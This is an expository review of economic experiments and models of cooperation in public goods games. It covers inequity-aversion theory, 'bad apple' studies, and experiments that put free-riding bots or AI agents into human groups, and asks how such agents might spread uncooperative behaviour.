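Uᵢ = πᵢ − λᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(πⱼ − πᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(πᵢ − πⱼ, 0)

Here πᵢ is the member's own payoff, and the sums run over the other n − 1 members. The number λ measures how much the member minds being behind, and β how much she minds being ahead. Someone with a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a poorer partner. The model assumes β is below 1, because few people would give up a dollar just to be less far ahead. It also assumes λ is at least as large as β, and λ can be much larger. Someone with a λ of 4 would pay a dollar to cut a richer partner's payoff by $1.25.

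The table shows one person's utility in the four-player game with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4. Her λ of 1 and β of 0.8 make her very fair-minded.

| The other three members | She gives 20 | She gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All give 20 | 32 | 28 |
| Two give 20 and an agent gives 0 | 17.3 | 25.3 |

When the other three members contribute everything, she prefers to give too, because earning 44 while they earn 24 would bother her more than the extra money would please her. When a selfish agent replaces one of them, keeping her tokens would earn her 36, the same as the agent, and she would feel guilty towards only two people, so she stops giving. The other two people can work this out, and if they resemble her, they stop as well.

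For the general case, let k be the number of members who would give nothing whatever the others did. A program with a fixed rule of zero counts, and so does anyone whose β is below 1 − α, because a token costs that person more than the relief from guilt is worth. Fehr and Schmidt prove that zero contributions by everyone is the only equilibrium if

k/(n − 1) > α/2

In an equilibrium, no member can do better by changing only her own choice. With a return of 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.2, so one free rider is enough in a group of four, two in a group of 10 and four in a group of 20.

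The reason is easiest to see if all the contributors give the same amount and one of them considers keeping a token. She saves 1 − α in money. She also narrows the gap with each of the k free riders by one token, and moves one token ahead of each of the other n − k − 1 contributors. She will go on giving only if the guilt outweighs both gains:

β × (n − k − 1)/(n − 1) ≥ (1 − α) + λ × k/(n − 1)

The inequality is easiest to satisfy when she feels as much guilt and as little envy as the model allows, with λ equal to β and both just below 1. It then requires (n − 2k − 1)/(n − 1) to be greater than 1 − α, which rearranges to k/(n − 1) < α/2. With more free riders than that, even she would hold back. If contributors give different amounts, the same argument applies to the contributor who gives the least, so unequal giving can't sustain cooperation either.

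### Fewer free riders may be enough

Four free riders in a group of 20 are enough to end cooperation even among extremely fair-minded people, because the condition allows for the most fair-minded people possible. Fewer may be enough among ordinary people.

Suppose a group has nine people and one agent that never gives, still with a return of 0.4. All nine people have a β of 0.9. Eight have a λ of 1, and one, who isn't selfish but intensely resents free riders, has a λ of 4. Without the agent, all nine could go on contributing. With it, the resentful person stops, because her guilt of 0.8 per token is less than the 1.04 she gains from savings and reduced envy. The other eight would have kept contributing with one free rider, but now there are two, so they stop too.

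Fehr and Schmidt use less generous values for real people. Based on the bargaining experiments, they set β at 0.6 for 40 percent of people and at 0.25 or zero for the rest. At a return of 0.4, someone with a β of 0.6 is indifferent about giving when everybody else gives, so a single free rider stops her from giving, whatever the size of the group. People with a lower β would never give.

On these figures, most human groups already contain someone who acts as the AI agent would. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that, with a return of 0.5, only 2.56 percent of randomly drawn groups of four consist entirely of people willing to give if the others do. Replacing one member with a self-interested agent lowers that 2.56 percent chance of cooperation being possible to zero. The agent would do the most damage in groups whose members have chosen each other well or are unusually cooperative for some other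 reason.

The result also depends on members having no response to free riders except keeping their own money. If members can pay to punish free riders, one sufficiently fair-minded person can be enough to sustain full contributions in the same model.

### Where real groups depart from the model

In a dozen experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the last round. This is fairly close to the model's prediction that almost everybody will give nothing. The model is much less accurate for the start of a game, when the Zurich students gave about 8 of their 20 tokens. Fehr and Schmidt compare the model with last rounds because players need time to understand the game and each other. The condition is therefore a guess about where contributions end up, and it doesn't predict how long they take to get there.

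The equilibrium also assumes that people know how many members will refuse to give. In practice they have to guess, and suspecting a free rider can stop people from giving just as an actual one can. In the simultaneous exchange of favours, suppose Ben has a λ of 1 and a β of 0.6, and that a fair-minded partner would do the favour while a selfish one would refuse. Ben will do it only if he thinks the chance of a selfish partner is below 3/16, or about 19 percent. Above that he refuses, though his partner may be someone just like him who was about to help.

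A more basic doubt is whether people have a stable dislike of inequality at all. Blanco and colleagues had the same 72 people play four games, and used two of them to measure how much each person minded being behind and being ahead. The model predicted the whole sample's behavior in the other games well. It predicted individual behavior less well, because a person's measured aversion to inequality was a poor predictor of what he or she did in a different game. Katuščák and Miklánek's estimate that dislike of unequal payoffs accounts for only about a quarter of conditional cooperation adds to this doubt. The model plausibly explains why one free rider could matter so much, but it would be a mistake to read "one in four, two in 10" as a forecast for any actual team.

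### One bad apple among people

In *One bad apple?*, de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014) identified selfish people and conditional cooperators beforehand, then assigned them to groups in known proportions. Groups with more selfish members achieved less. The selfish members gave less and led the conditional cooperators to give less too, an effect that grew with the number of selfish members. Telling people which types were in their group did not change these results.

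*One Bad Apple* (2009), a preliminary version of the study, describes the design and gives early figures that may differ from the published ones. The 102 participants played 15 rounds in fixed groups of three, with 20 tokens and a return of 0.5. About half the groups knew their mix of types. Members gave these average amounts in the first round.

| Group | Mix known | Mix unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 conditional cooperators | 16.0 | 9.5 |
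| 2 conditional cooperators, 1 selfish | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| 1 conditional cooperator, 2 selfish | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| 3 selfish | 5.9 | 4.4 |

Part of the drop from 16 to 9.1 is arithmetic, because the average includes the selfish member. But the other two members also seem to have given less, even before they had seen the selfish member do anything. If that member gave nothing, the other two gave 13.6 each, which is still less than 16.

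The evidence for the apparent benefit of knowing that a group has no selfish members is weaker. Only nine people, in three groups, knew this. In a practice round before they learned anything about their groups, they had already given 13.8 tokens on average, compared with 9.5 for the conditional cooperators who would stay uninformed. About two thirds of the later difference therefore already existed in the practice round. This may be why the draft reports an effect of information and the published paper doesn't.

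In the draft, contributions also fell in groups made up entirely of conditional cooperators. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that these people disappointed each other, because they reacted more strongly when others gave less than expected than when others gave more. Differing expectations can lower a group's average only if reactions are uneven in this way, but the difference was small. People cut their next contribution by 0.067 tokens for each token by which others fell short of expectations, and raised it by 0.054 for each token by which others exceeded them.

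The damage from selfish members was also gradual. Adding one reduced contributions but didn't end them, whereas in Fehr and Schmidt's model one would be enough to end cooperation in a group of three. But even in groups of three selfish people, members gave 4 to 6 tokens each in the first round, although the experimenters had picked them for giving little or nothing in the earlier test. A program that always gives zero would be a harsher test than any of these groups faced.

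Information matters more in experiments with pairs. In *Inequity Aversion and Individual Behavior in Public Good Games* (2007), Dannenberg, Riechmann and colleagues measured people's λ and β with bargaining games and then matched them into pairs by type. Both the dislike of being ahead and knowledge of the partner's type strongly influenced behaviour. Knowing one other player's type removes nearly all the uncertainty about others in a pair, but in a larger group the remaining members are still unknown. Several rounds of play reveal much of this information anyway.

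Selfish people can also change their behaviour. In a two-person game described in *Making good cider out of bad apples* (Nagatsu, Larsen and colleagues, 2018), players could signal how much they expected the other to contribute, and this raised cooperation among would-be free riders. A language-model agent might also respond to such a signal, depending on its instructions, but a bot with a fixed rule can't.

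### Why conventions tip at a different point

People sometimes cite 25 percent as the share of a population that can change everyone's behaviour. The figure comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), which tested the idea on 194 people in 10 online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. A pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

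The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, confederates made up at most 21 percent of the members, and only 6 percent of the ordinary members were using the new name at the end. In the other five, confederates made up 25 percent or more, and most members adopted the new name. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

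In Centola and colleagues' model, people remember about their last 12 meetings and use the name most likely to match their partner's. If 15 percent of members push the new name and everybody else uses the old one, a person has less than a one in a thousand chance of having heard the new name in most of those 12 meetings. At 25 percent, the chance is about one in 70. Those few people switch, others meet them, and the new name spreads. A smaller minority also wins occasional converts, but in the experiment those converts all switched back.

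This mechanism depends on a reward for matching one's partners, which the public goods game lacks. Someone whose partners all use the new name loses money by sticking to the old one. In the public goods game, a player earns more by keeping their tokens, whatever the others do. Selfish agents therefore don't have to reach a critical share before keeping becomes the more profitable choice, and even if a quarter of the players always gave everything, giving would not become profitable for the rest.

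A public goods game can still have a tipping point if people want to match each other for reasons other than money. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* tests a theory in which pressure to conform creates the threshold. Such pressure is common in workplaces and neighbourhoods. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the wish to match comes from guilt and envy, and the critical share of free riders among the other members is half the return. At a return of 0.5 this happens to be 25 percent, the same figure as for the names, but it is 5 percent at a return of 0.1 and 40 percent at 0.8. Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent is not a universal value even for conventions.

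## Experiments that put free-riding bots into human groups

Unlike the selfish people in de Oliveira and colleagues' groups, a bot can give nothing in every round regardless of what others do, so experimenters can be more confident that it caused any change in people's behaviour. Two experiments have placed such bots in public goods games with people, and their results seem to conflict. Suri and Watts found that people gave less when one of their neighbours was a free-riding bot. Mutzner and colleagues found no significant difference between groups with a free-riding bot and groups with a generous one.

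### Free riders in networks of 24

Suri and Watts ran their games online with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each player in the 24-player networks had five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. Each contributed point earned 0.4 points for the contributor and 0.4 for each neighbour. After each round, players saw what each neighbour had contributed, but not what each had earned.

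The networks differed in how often a player's neighbours were also neighbours of each other. At one extreme, players were split into four separate groups of six, and each played only with the other five in their group. At the other extreme, the network was random, and a player's neighbours mostly played with people the player did not play with.

In some sessions, bots filled four of the 24 positions and gave either 10 points in every round or 0 in every round. Suri and Watts spaced the bots out so that nearly all of the 20 people had exactly one among their five neighbours. They did not tell people about the bots. About 70 percent of first-round contributions were either 0 or 10 anyway, so a bot that gave one of those amounts would not have looked odd at the start.

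| Condition | Sessions | People per session |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 23 | 24 |
| Four bots that give 10, spaced out | 13 | 20 |
| Four bots that give 0, spaced out | 17 | 20 |
| Four bots that give 10, in two adjacent pairs | 20 | 20 |

People gave more when they had a generous bot as a neighbour and less when they had a free-riding one. Suri and Watts chart these changes without stating their size. For the generous bots, they report the ratio of the extra points that the 20 people gave to the extra points that the four bots gave, relative to ordinary players in the same positions. This ratio was between 0.80 and 1.38, depending on the network, and close to 1 in three of the five networks.

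This ratio allows a rough estimate of the bots' effect. Suppose people in sessions without bots give 4 of their 10 points. *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017) reports the same average, 40 percent, across 71 studies. Four generous bots then add 24 points per round. At a ratio of 1, the 20 people add another 24 points, or 1.2 each.

A free-riding bot gives 4 points less than an ordinary player would. If people respond to it as strongly as they do to a generous bot, each of its five neighbours gives 0.8 points less, another 4 points in total. The bot would therefore reduce total giving by 8 points, twice the loss from its own free-riding.

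The effect was no larger in close-knit networks. Two people connected to each other and to the same bot gave more similar amounts than two unconnected people, both giving more alongside a generous bot and less alongside a free rider. A group whose members all deal with one another therefore seems to have no special protection against a free rider.

The 17 free-riding sessions are weaker evidence than their number suggests. They had 340 places for people, but all the players came from a panel of 152, some of whom played dozens of games. Nine of the sessions also used the same kind of network. Suri and Watts ran the sessions without bots first and added bots later, so the panel might have become less generous over time regardless of the bots. To check this, they ran more all-human sessions at the end, and people gave slightly more than at the beginning.

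### Whether the damage spreads

Someone who gives less because of a bot also lowers the average that her other neighbours see, so the bot could reduce giving among people who never play with it. The sessions with spaced-out bots can't show whether this happens, because people in them were both next to one bot and two steps away from others. Suri and Watts therefore ran the 20 sessions with generous bots in adjacent pairs. Some people had two bots as neighbours, while others had none but played with someone who did.

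People two steps away from the bots gave slightly less than people in the same positions did in sessions without bots, so generosity did not spread beyond direct neighbours. Suri and Watts did not repeat this test with free-riding bots.

People with two generous bots as neighbours gave more than people with none, but less than people with one. Suri and Watts suggest that people want others to contribute first, but that very generous neighbours tempt them to free ride. The comparison is not quite fair, because people with one generous bot came from sessions in which nearly everybody else had one nearby too. Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't apply to free-riding bots, because nobody can take advantage of a neighbour who gives nothing. Two free-riding bots could easily do more damage than one.

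In *Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network*, Liu, Safin and colleagues (2015) tested whether selfishness spreads. They had 125 students play two rounds of a two-person public goods game with 10 tokens, each round with a different partner. For about half the students, the first partner was a program that gave either 1 token or 9. Each of the remaining students had one of these students as their first partner, which put them two steps from the program. Nobody knew that any partner was a program.

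Students who had played with the selfish program cut their giving from 4.48 tokens to 2.90 when they played with someone new. Those who had played with the generous program raised theirs from 4.28 to 4.84, but this increase could be due to chance. Students also expected their new partner to give less after the selfish program (2.48 tokens) than after the generous one (5.22).

Two steps away, the difference almost disappeared. Students at the end of a selfish chain gave 3.52 tokens, and those at the end of a generous chain gave 3.81. Liu and colleagues explain that people adjust their usual giving up or down rather than copy what they see. A naturally generous person who has met a selfish partner may still give more than most people, so the next person sees no selfishness to react to.

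The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect at the second step. The first students' contributions differed by about 0.24 tokens for each token of difference between the programs. If the next students responded at the same rate to the 1.9-token gap they saw, their contributions would differ by about half a token. With 31 students in each chain and contributions this varied, the margin of error was about 1.5 tokens either way. The damage from a free rider probably shrinks quickly with distance, but neither experiment shows that it stops after one step.

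Other experiments also suggest that selfishness spreads between direct neighbours at least as easily as generosity. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed games played without bots in groups of about 20 people. In networks with fixed neighbours, people with more cooperating neighbours were more likely to start cooperating, and people with more defecting neighbours were more likely to stop. It also cites three earlier experiments in which only defection spread. People in those experiments could see how much each neighbour had earned, so they could see that defectors were earning more.

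### One bot and three people

Mutzner and colleagues recruited people online and put them in groups of three people and one bot. In each of ten rounds, every member received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grew by half and was split equally, so each token contributed returned 0.375 tokens to every member. After each round, people saw the group's total contribution and their own earnings, but not what any other member had given.

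The experiment had six conditions, which combined two labels for the bot (human or AI) with three strategies (giving all 100 tokens, giving nothing or matching the group's last average). Mutzner and colleagues analysed data from the 236 participants who passed the checks. Of these, 114 thought the fourth player was human and 122 thought it was an AI.

The researchers expected people to give less alongside an AI and the free-riding bot to erode cooperation. Their main analysis supported neither prediction. It modeled a person's next contribution using her own contribution in the last round, the others' contributions in that round, the label and the bot's strategy.

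| What changes | Estimated change in a person's next contribution | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Others gave 1 token more last round | +0.14 | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| The person gave 1 token more last round | +0.28 | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| The fourth player has a human label instead of an AI label | +1.09 | −5.31 to 7.49 |
| The bot matches the average instead of giving 100 | −2.82 | −8.24 to 2.59 |
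| The bot gives 0 instead of 100 | +1.10 | −4.54 to 6.73 |

A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that two conditions are the same, so Mutzner and colleagues also tested whether their data could rule out a difference between the labels larger than 5 tokens in 100. The average difference was about half a token, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3.9 tokens less with an AI label to 2.9 tokens more. They concluded that any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens. This equivalence test was not in their preregistered analysis plan, and it covered only the label, not the bot's strategy.

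People's answers afterwards suggest they paid little attention to which member was the machine. Most people in the AI groups thought the AI had contributed to the group's success, although the bot gave nothing in about a third of these groups. In a final one-round game with a supposed member of the same group, people also cooperated about as often whichever label they had seen.

### What the bot's strategy could have changed

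The last row of the table estimates how a free-riding bot affects people's contributions when the amount they see the others give is held constant. But the bot would lower contributions mainly by lowering that amount, so the analysis removes most of the effect it was meant to measure. The apparent lack of harm in that row therefore doesn't show that the bot is harmless. In the same way, a study that compared only smokers and non-smokers with equally healthy lungs would miss much of the harm from smoking.

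The other numbers in the table allow an estimate of the full effect. Mutzner and colleagues do not define exactly how they measured the others' contributions, but the figures fit an average. If the variable were a sum, the equation would predict contributions of about 60 tokens, whereas the typical person gave about 41. This estimate therefore assumes that the variable is the average contribution of the other three members, including the bot.

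Let G be the long-run gap between what people give in a group whose bot always gives 100 and what they give in a group whose bot gives nothing. Each person has given G more in the last round and has seen the bot give 100 more and the two other people give G more each. The gap must therefore satisfy

G = 0.28 × G + 0.14 × (100 + 2 × G)/3

which gives a G of about 7.4 tokens. People would reach most of that gap by the third or fourth round. The estimate is imprecise, because the confidence interval around 0.14 allows anything from about 2 to 14 tokens. The strategy coefficient of 1.10, which slightly favours the groups with a free rider, would reduce the gap to just under 6.

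A generous bot is also an unusual point of comparison. An AI free rider that takes a colleague's place should be compared with an ordinary person, who gives about 41 tokens. On the same figures, the other three people would each give about 3 tokens less after the replacement. Mutzner and colleagues had no groups of four people, so they could not measure this difference directly.

Mutzner and colleagues describe the variable as the group's contribution in the previous round, which suggests that it includes the bot. If it instead covers only the two other people, the strategy coefficients include a person's direct reaction to the bot and are better evidence that the free rider had little effect.

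Comparing average contributions under each strategy would avoid the problem, but the paper describes those averages inconsistently. Groups with a free-riding bot rank in the middle in one passage and lowest in another, while the regression places them slightly above groups with a generous bot.

The experiment was also too small to measure such differences well. Participants' average contributions had a standard deviation of about 21 tokens, and about 79 people played with each type of bot. A comparison of this size would detect a true gap of 7 tokens only slightly more than half the time, and a gap of 3 tokens about one time in seven. The true chances are lower, because this calculation assumes that the three people in a group did not influence each other. The 236 participants formed only about 79 groups, or roughly 13 for each of the six conditions.

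The estimate for the label has a milder version of the same problem. If an AI label made people less generous from the start, the variables for past giving would absorb some of that effect, and the label coefficient would capture only part of it. Based on the model's coefficients, the full long-run effect would be about 1.6 times the direct one. The confidence interval would then run from about 6.3 tokens less with an AI label to 4.7 more, so its lower end would be slightly past the 5-token limit. The label still looks unlikely to have a large effect in this setting.

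### Why the results differ

The results of the two experiments differ less than their headlines suggest, because Mutzner and colleagues' coefficients imply that a free rider lowers contributions. The effects still differ in size, and the table puts them on a common scale. The first column uses the ratio of 1 from Suri and Watts and assumes that people respond equally to generous and selfish bots.

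| | Suri and Watts | Mutzner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bots among the other players a person deals with | 1 in 5 | 1 in 3 |
| What people saw | Each neighbour's contribution | The group's total |
| Gap in people's giving between a bot that gives everything and one that gives nothing | About 20% of the endowment | About 7% of the endowment |
| Extra giving when the others' average rises by 1 token | About 0.55 tokens | About 0.2 tokens |

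Group size can't explain the difference. A bot that makes up a third of the other players should change people's giving more than one that makes up a fifth, but its estimated effect was smaller. People in the small groups seem to have reacted much less to what others gave. For comparison, the average person in Fischbacher and Gächter's Zurich experiment gave 0.425 tokens more for each token the others added.

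Mutzner and colleagues suggest that people reacted weakly because they couldn't see individual contributions. If a person learns that the other three members gave 82 tokens in total, she can't tell whether two people gave 41 each and the bot gave nothing, or all three were a little stingy and gave about 27 each. In the network experiment, she would have seen the same neighbour give nothing round after round.

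Hiding individual contributions matters only if people respond to something besides the average, because they can work out the average from the total. Seeing individual contributions might reduce cooperation if people resent a particular free rider or copy the lowest contribution. But it could also protect cooperation, because someone who sees two colleagues give generously and a third give nothing can match the two and ignore the third.

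Experiments without bots don't settle which of these effects is stronger. Jordan and colleagues cite a public goods experiment in which players received less accurate information about individual decisions but still learned the true average. Cooperation did not change significantly. In *Designing feedback in voluntary contribution games* (Irlenbusch, Rilke and Walkowitz, 2018), people saw only the highest or only the lowest contribution in their group. Those who did not know which they were seeing gave more after seeing the highest and less after seeing the lowest. Among those who did know, seeing the highest or the lowest made no difference to how much they gave. A single free rider may therefore do more harm when people mistake its behaviour for what is normal in the group.

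Fiala and Suetens compared 122 versions of the public goods game that gave players different information. After accounting for the return per token, people gave about 6 percentage points more of their endowment in games that showed each member's contribution, and about 12 points less in games that showed each member's earnings. These comparisons are between studies that may have differed in other ways, and neither difference was statistically significant before the adjustment. Still, the results suggest that seeing a member give nothing may harm cooperation less than seeing that member earn the most.

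The players also differed in experience. Everyone in Suri and Watts's panel had played the game before, so they may have better understood how their neighbours' choices affected them. Each point they contributed also produced 2.4 points for the six people who shared it, compared with 1.5 in the small groups. Neither experiment varied these features, so nobody knows how much of the gap each one explains.

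Doubts about the cover story seem less important. In Mutzner and colleagues' experiment, 44 people (18.6 percent) said they had at some point doubted the description of their group. The label still had no significant effect when the researchers excluded these people. Such doubts could weaken the effect of a label, but they explain a weak response to the bot's strategy less well, because the bot's contributions actually changed the total and everyone's earnings.

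### Visible agents that people know are machines

An employee whose team includes an AI agent will often know that it is a machine and be able to see what it does. Neither experiment covers this situation. People in Suri and Watts's networks could watch the free rider but did not know it was a bot. Suri and Watts thought a general warning about automated players would not have changed their results, but did not test this. In Mutzner and colleagues' groups, people could know that one member was an AI, but they couldn't tell which contributions were its own.

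Experiments with language-model agents are only beginning to fill this gap. In the student thesis *Beyond Human Players*, Smith had people play a public goods game with ChatGPT and gave them different amounts of information about their opponents. The information did not significantly change how much they contributed. ChatGPT was more generous than the human players, and people tended to exploit generous players whether or not they were human. The thesis therefore adds evidence about free riding on a generous machine, but little about how people respond to a selfish one.

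Most of these experiments also involve a single agent or bots that follow fixed rules. A team at New York University is studying people who face several generative AI agents at once, according to NYU Shanghai's project description, *Characterizing the Values and Norms in Multi-Agent Human-AI Collaboration*. Several agents that run on the same model could affect a group more than the same number of selfish people would. Four selfish people may hold back at different times and for different reasons, but four copies of one model may all hold back in the same round. People who see that could reasonably conclude that hardly anyone is contributing.

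## How dealings with machines change the way people treat one another

A free-riding agent could also do harm outside its group if playing with it changes how people later treat others. In a study by Liu and colleagues, students gave less to a new partner after playing with a selfish program, but they thought the program was a person. Someone who knows that a selfish partner is a machine might dismiss the experience as irrelevant to dealing with people, or might still treat others differently afterward.

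People carry habits from one game to another. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. As in Ann and Ben's exchange of favours, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation could be profitable in the long run in only some of the games. According to *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, people who had played those games later gave more money to a stranger who could do nothing in return than the other players did. One explanation is that people make a habit of whatever usually works and then keep to it where it no longer benefits them. A machine that makes cooperation unprofitable might train people out of the habit of cooperating in the same way.

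### A bot first, then a person

In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) looked for two kinds of spillover. In behavioural spillover, people treat a new partner as the previous one treated them. In emotional spillover, dealing with a bot lowers later cooperation, however well the bot behaved, because people feel less empathy for a machine and remain less empathetic afterwards.

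In the study's two experiments, 4,171 participants made 83,411 decisions. Each person first played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a partner described as either a bot or another participant. The partner was always a program that cooperated every time, defected every time, chose at random, or played tit for tat (cooperating in the first round and then repeating the other player's last choice). Each person then played ten more rounds with a new partner who really was another participant.

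Harrell and Traeger report the results as odds ratios. The odds of cooperating are the chance that a person cooperates divided by the chance that she doesn't. The table shows how much different first partners multiplied those odds in the second ten rounds.

| Difference in the first partner | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bot instead of a supposed human | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Tit for tat instead of random choices | 3.11 | 1.93 |
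| Always cooperated instead of random choices | 1.86 | 1.60 |
| Always defected instead of random choices (change per round) | 0.66 | 0.88 |

For someone who would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of cooperating with the new person, the Study 1 figures imply that having played with a bot instead of a supposed human lowers that chance to 32 percent, and having played with a tit-for-tat partner instead of a random one raises it to 76 percent. People who had faced constant defection began about as cooperatively as those who had faced random choices, but then fell behind. If the random-choice group stayed at 50 percent, the constant-defection group would be at 40 percent one round later and 22 percent after three. Someone who nearly always cooperates or nearly always defects would change much less, so average cooperation moved less than these examples suggest.

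Study 1 probably exaggerates the effects, because it paired people whose first partners had been of the same kind. Two people who had both just faced a defecting bot could easily provoke each other. People who had played with a bot were also more doubtful that their new partner was real. In Study 2, Harrell and Traeger paired people without regard to their first partner, and this difference in suspicion disappeared on average. The spillovers shrank but persisted: a 50 percent chance of cooperating would fall to about 43 percent after playing with a bot.

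The harm also outlasted the benefits in Study 2. The benefit of an earlier tit-for-tat partner was gone by the fifth round, and the benefit of a partner that always cooperated was gone by the third. The harm from a partner that always defected appeared by the fourth round and lasted until the game ended. One analysis found that people were especially suspicious about whether their new partner was real after playing with a defecting bot, and these doubts may explain some of the harm.

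The partner's conduct had about the same effect whether people thought it was a bot or a human, so the ratios can be multiplied. On the Study 2 figures, people who had played with a tit-for-tat bot started with odds 1.4 times as high as those who had played with a supposed human choosing at random. By the fifth round, the odds after an always-defecting bot were a little under half of those after the supposed human. An AI partner's behaviour can therefore matter more than the fact that it is a machine, and a selfish AI partner has both disadvantages. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, also cites research in which artificial agents placed inside groups reduced people's favouritism towards their own group.

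Everyone in both experiments had a first partner before the second, so the bots may have made people less cooperative, or ten rounds with a supposed human may have made them more so. The distinction matters a good deal if an AI agent is added to a team, but hardly matters if the agent replaces a human colleague, because the team then loses the benefit of that colleague either way.

The analysis may also understate the spillovers. Harrell and Traeger adjusted for how often each person had cooperated in the first ten rounds, but the first partner had already influenced those choices. Someone who got used to defecting against a bot and kept defecting afterward would count partly as uncooperative from the start.

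To test the role of empathy, Harrell and Traeger asked participants in Study 2 how they felt about their first partner after learning what it was but before playing. Those expecting a bot scored 0.91 points lower on the empathy scale, and each additional point was associated with 12 percent higher odds of cooperating with the later human partner. After controlling for empathy, the odds ratio for having played with a bot moved from 0.74 to 0.82, so empathy would explain about a third of the drop in cooperation. This may be an overestimate, because people who empathize with a bot may be kinder to everyone, and the experiment didn't measure their general empathy beforehand. Harrell and Traeger also suggest that people may find bots predictable and be warier when they switch to a human.

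Other studies leave the size of the effect uncertain. Mutzner and colleagues found no evidence that the bot's label or strategy changed how people later treated one another, but they had only one decision from each of 236 people and could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in Study 2. Harrell and Traeger cite experiments in which people whom an algorithm had treated unfairly became less willing to punish an unfair human.

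The bots in these experiments were pictures of robots that couldn't talk. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the language model GPT-5.2. A chat before the first round raised their cooperation from 49 to 84 percent, no lower than with a human partner under similar conditions. The emotional spillover may be weaker if people can warm to a machine that talks, but this experiment didn't test how they then treated a new human partner. But Tey, Mazar and colleagues found that people were more demanding and less warm when talking to an AI than when they thought they were talking to a person. These conversations took place before the people evaluated a human.

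### When a machine removes the need to give way

A machine can also weaken a norm without being selfish or hostile. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, studied 300 people in pairs. Each pair used web browsers to drive two small robotic cars towards each other from opposite ends of a single-lane track. The faster a driver reached the goal, the more they earned, up to $1.50 per round. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a car's speed by 75 percent, but if neither driver gave way, the cars crashed and both earned nothing. Each pair played ten rounds, so they could take turns giving way.

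Suppose a driver earns 10 points for a clear run but loses 4 of them by giving way. Drivers who take turns earn 10 and 6 alternately, an average of 8. If both always give way, they earn 6 each, and if neither does, they earn nothing. Now suppose the cars have an automatic steering system that turns both aside at the last moment if neither driver gives way, and each driver loses only 1 point. Going straight then earns 10 if the other driver gives way and 9 if not, while giving way still earns 6, so neither driver has any reason to give way.

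Shirado and colleagues compared manual driving, automatic steering, automatic braking, and both systems together. Automatic braking stopped the car once before a collision, then left the driver to decide what to do next. Half the pairs could send each other two short messages, one offering the right of way and one saying thanks. The table shows the share of rounds that were part of a turn-taking sequence.

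| Driving system | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both systems | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Among pairs who couldn't send messages, one driver gave way to the other in about 35 percent of rounds with manual driving, 49 percent with automatic braking and 5 percent with automatic steering. Automatic braking gave people time to see what the other driver was doing and respond. With automatic steering, they drove fast and straight and usually let the machine swerve for them. Drivers who could send messages did so 42 percent of the time with manual driving but only 15 percent with automatic steering.

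The drivers with automatic steering earned more than drivers in any other version, including the manual drivers who successfully took turns, so in this game they stopped using a norm they no longer needed. Losing the norm becomes a problem if people need it later, or somewhere the machine can't help.

The version with both systems suggests that payoffs are only part of the explanation. In that version, letting the machine swerve cost more than swerving oneself, so taking turns was again the most profitable arrangement. But even with messages, pairs took turns in only 5.3 percent of rounds, compared with 24.7 percent in manual driving. Shirado and colleagues suggest that once a head-on crash was impossible, people no longer felt they had a problem to solve together. However, each figure in the table comes from just 15 pairs, and four pairs who took turns throughout would be enough to produce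 the 24.7 percent.

In a further experiment, 15 pairs drove five rounds with automatic steering and then five without it. They gave way no more often after the system went off, although the risk of crashing had returned. Another 15 pairs did the reverse, and changed their driving almost as soon as the system came on. People seem to drop the habit of reciprocity faster than they rebuild it, but five rounds leave little time for rebuilding, and a modest recovery could go undetected with so few pairs.

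Agents that settle calendars and budgets for their owners could remove similar occasions for give and take. Two colleagues who used to trade favours over meeting times might stop once their agents did the scheduling, even if both agents were fair. A driving game is weak evidence for what would happen in an office, where colleagues have many other chances to do each other favours.

### How far the effects travel

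If someone who has met a selfish machine is less generous to the next person, that next person may be less generous to others. Fowler and Christakis (2010), in *Cooperative behavior cascades in human social networks*, reported such chains among people. They reanalysed public goods games with 240 participants and the usual group size, endowment and return. The groups changed after each of the six rounds and nobody met the same person twice, so participants couldn't use a later contribution to repay or punish someone from an earlier group.

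For each extra token one member gave, the others each gave 0.19 tokens more to their next group. People in that next group gave about 0.07 tokens more in the round after, although they had never met the first person. In a version of the game that allowed punishment, Fowler and Christakis also found an effect of 0.06 tokens at a third step.

"Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks" concludes that each extra token a person gave led others to give about three more over the course of the game. The three people who saw the extra token each gave 0.19, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.17 tokens more in the next four rounds, or about 1.8 tokens in total. The nine people who then played with those three added about 1.2 more. If selfishness spread in the same way, an AI agent that gave nothing in the first round, where an ordinary person would have given 8 tokens, would reduce contributions in later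 groups by about 24 tokens.

That figure is probably too high. The sum includes only the statistically significant estimates, which tend to be the ones inflated by chance. The regressions also estimate what people would have given if contributions could go below 0 or above 20, so actual contributions changed by less.

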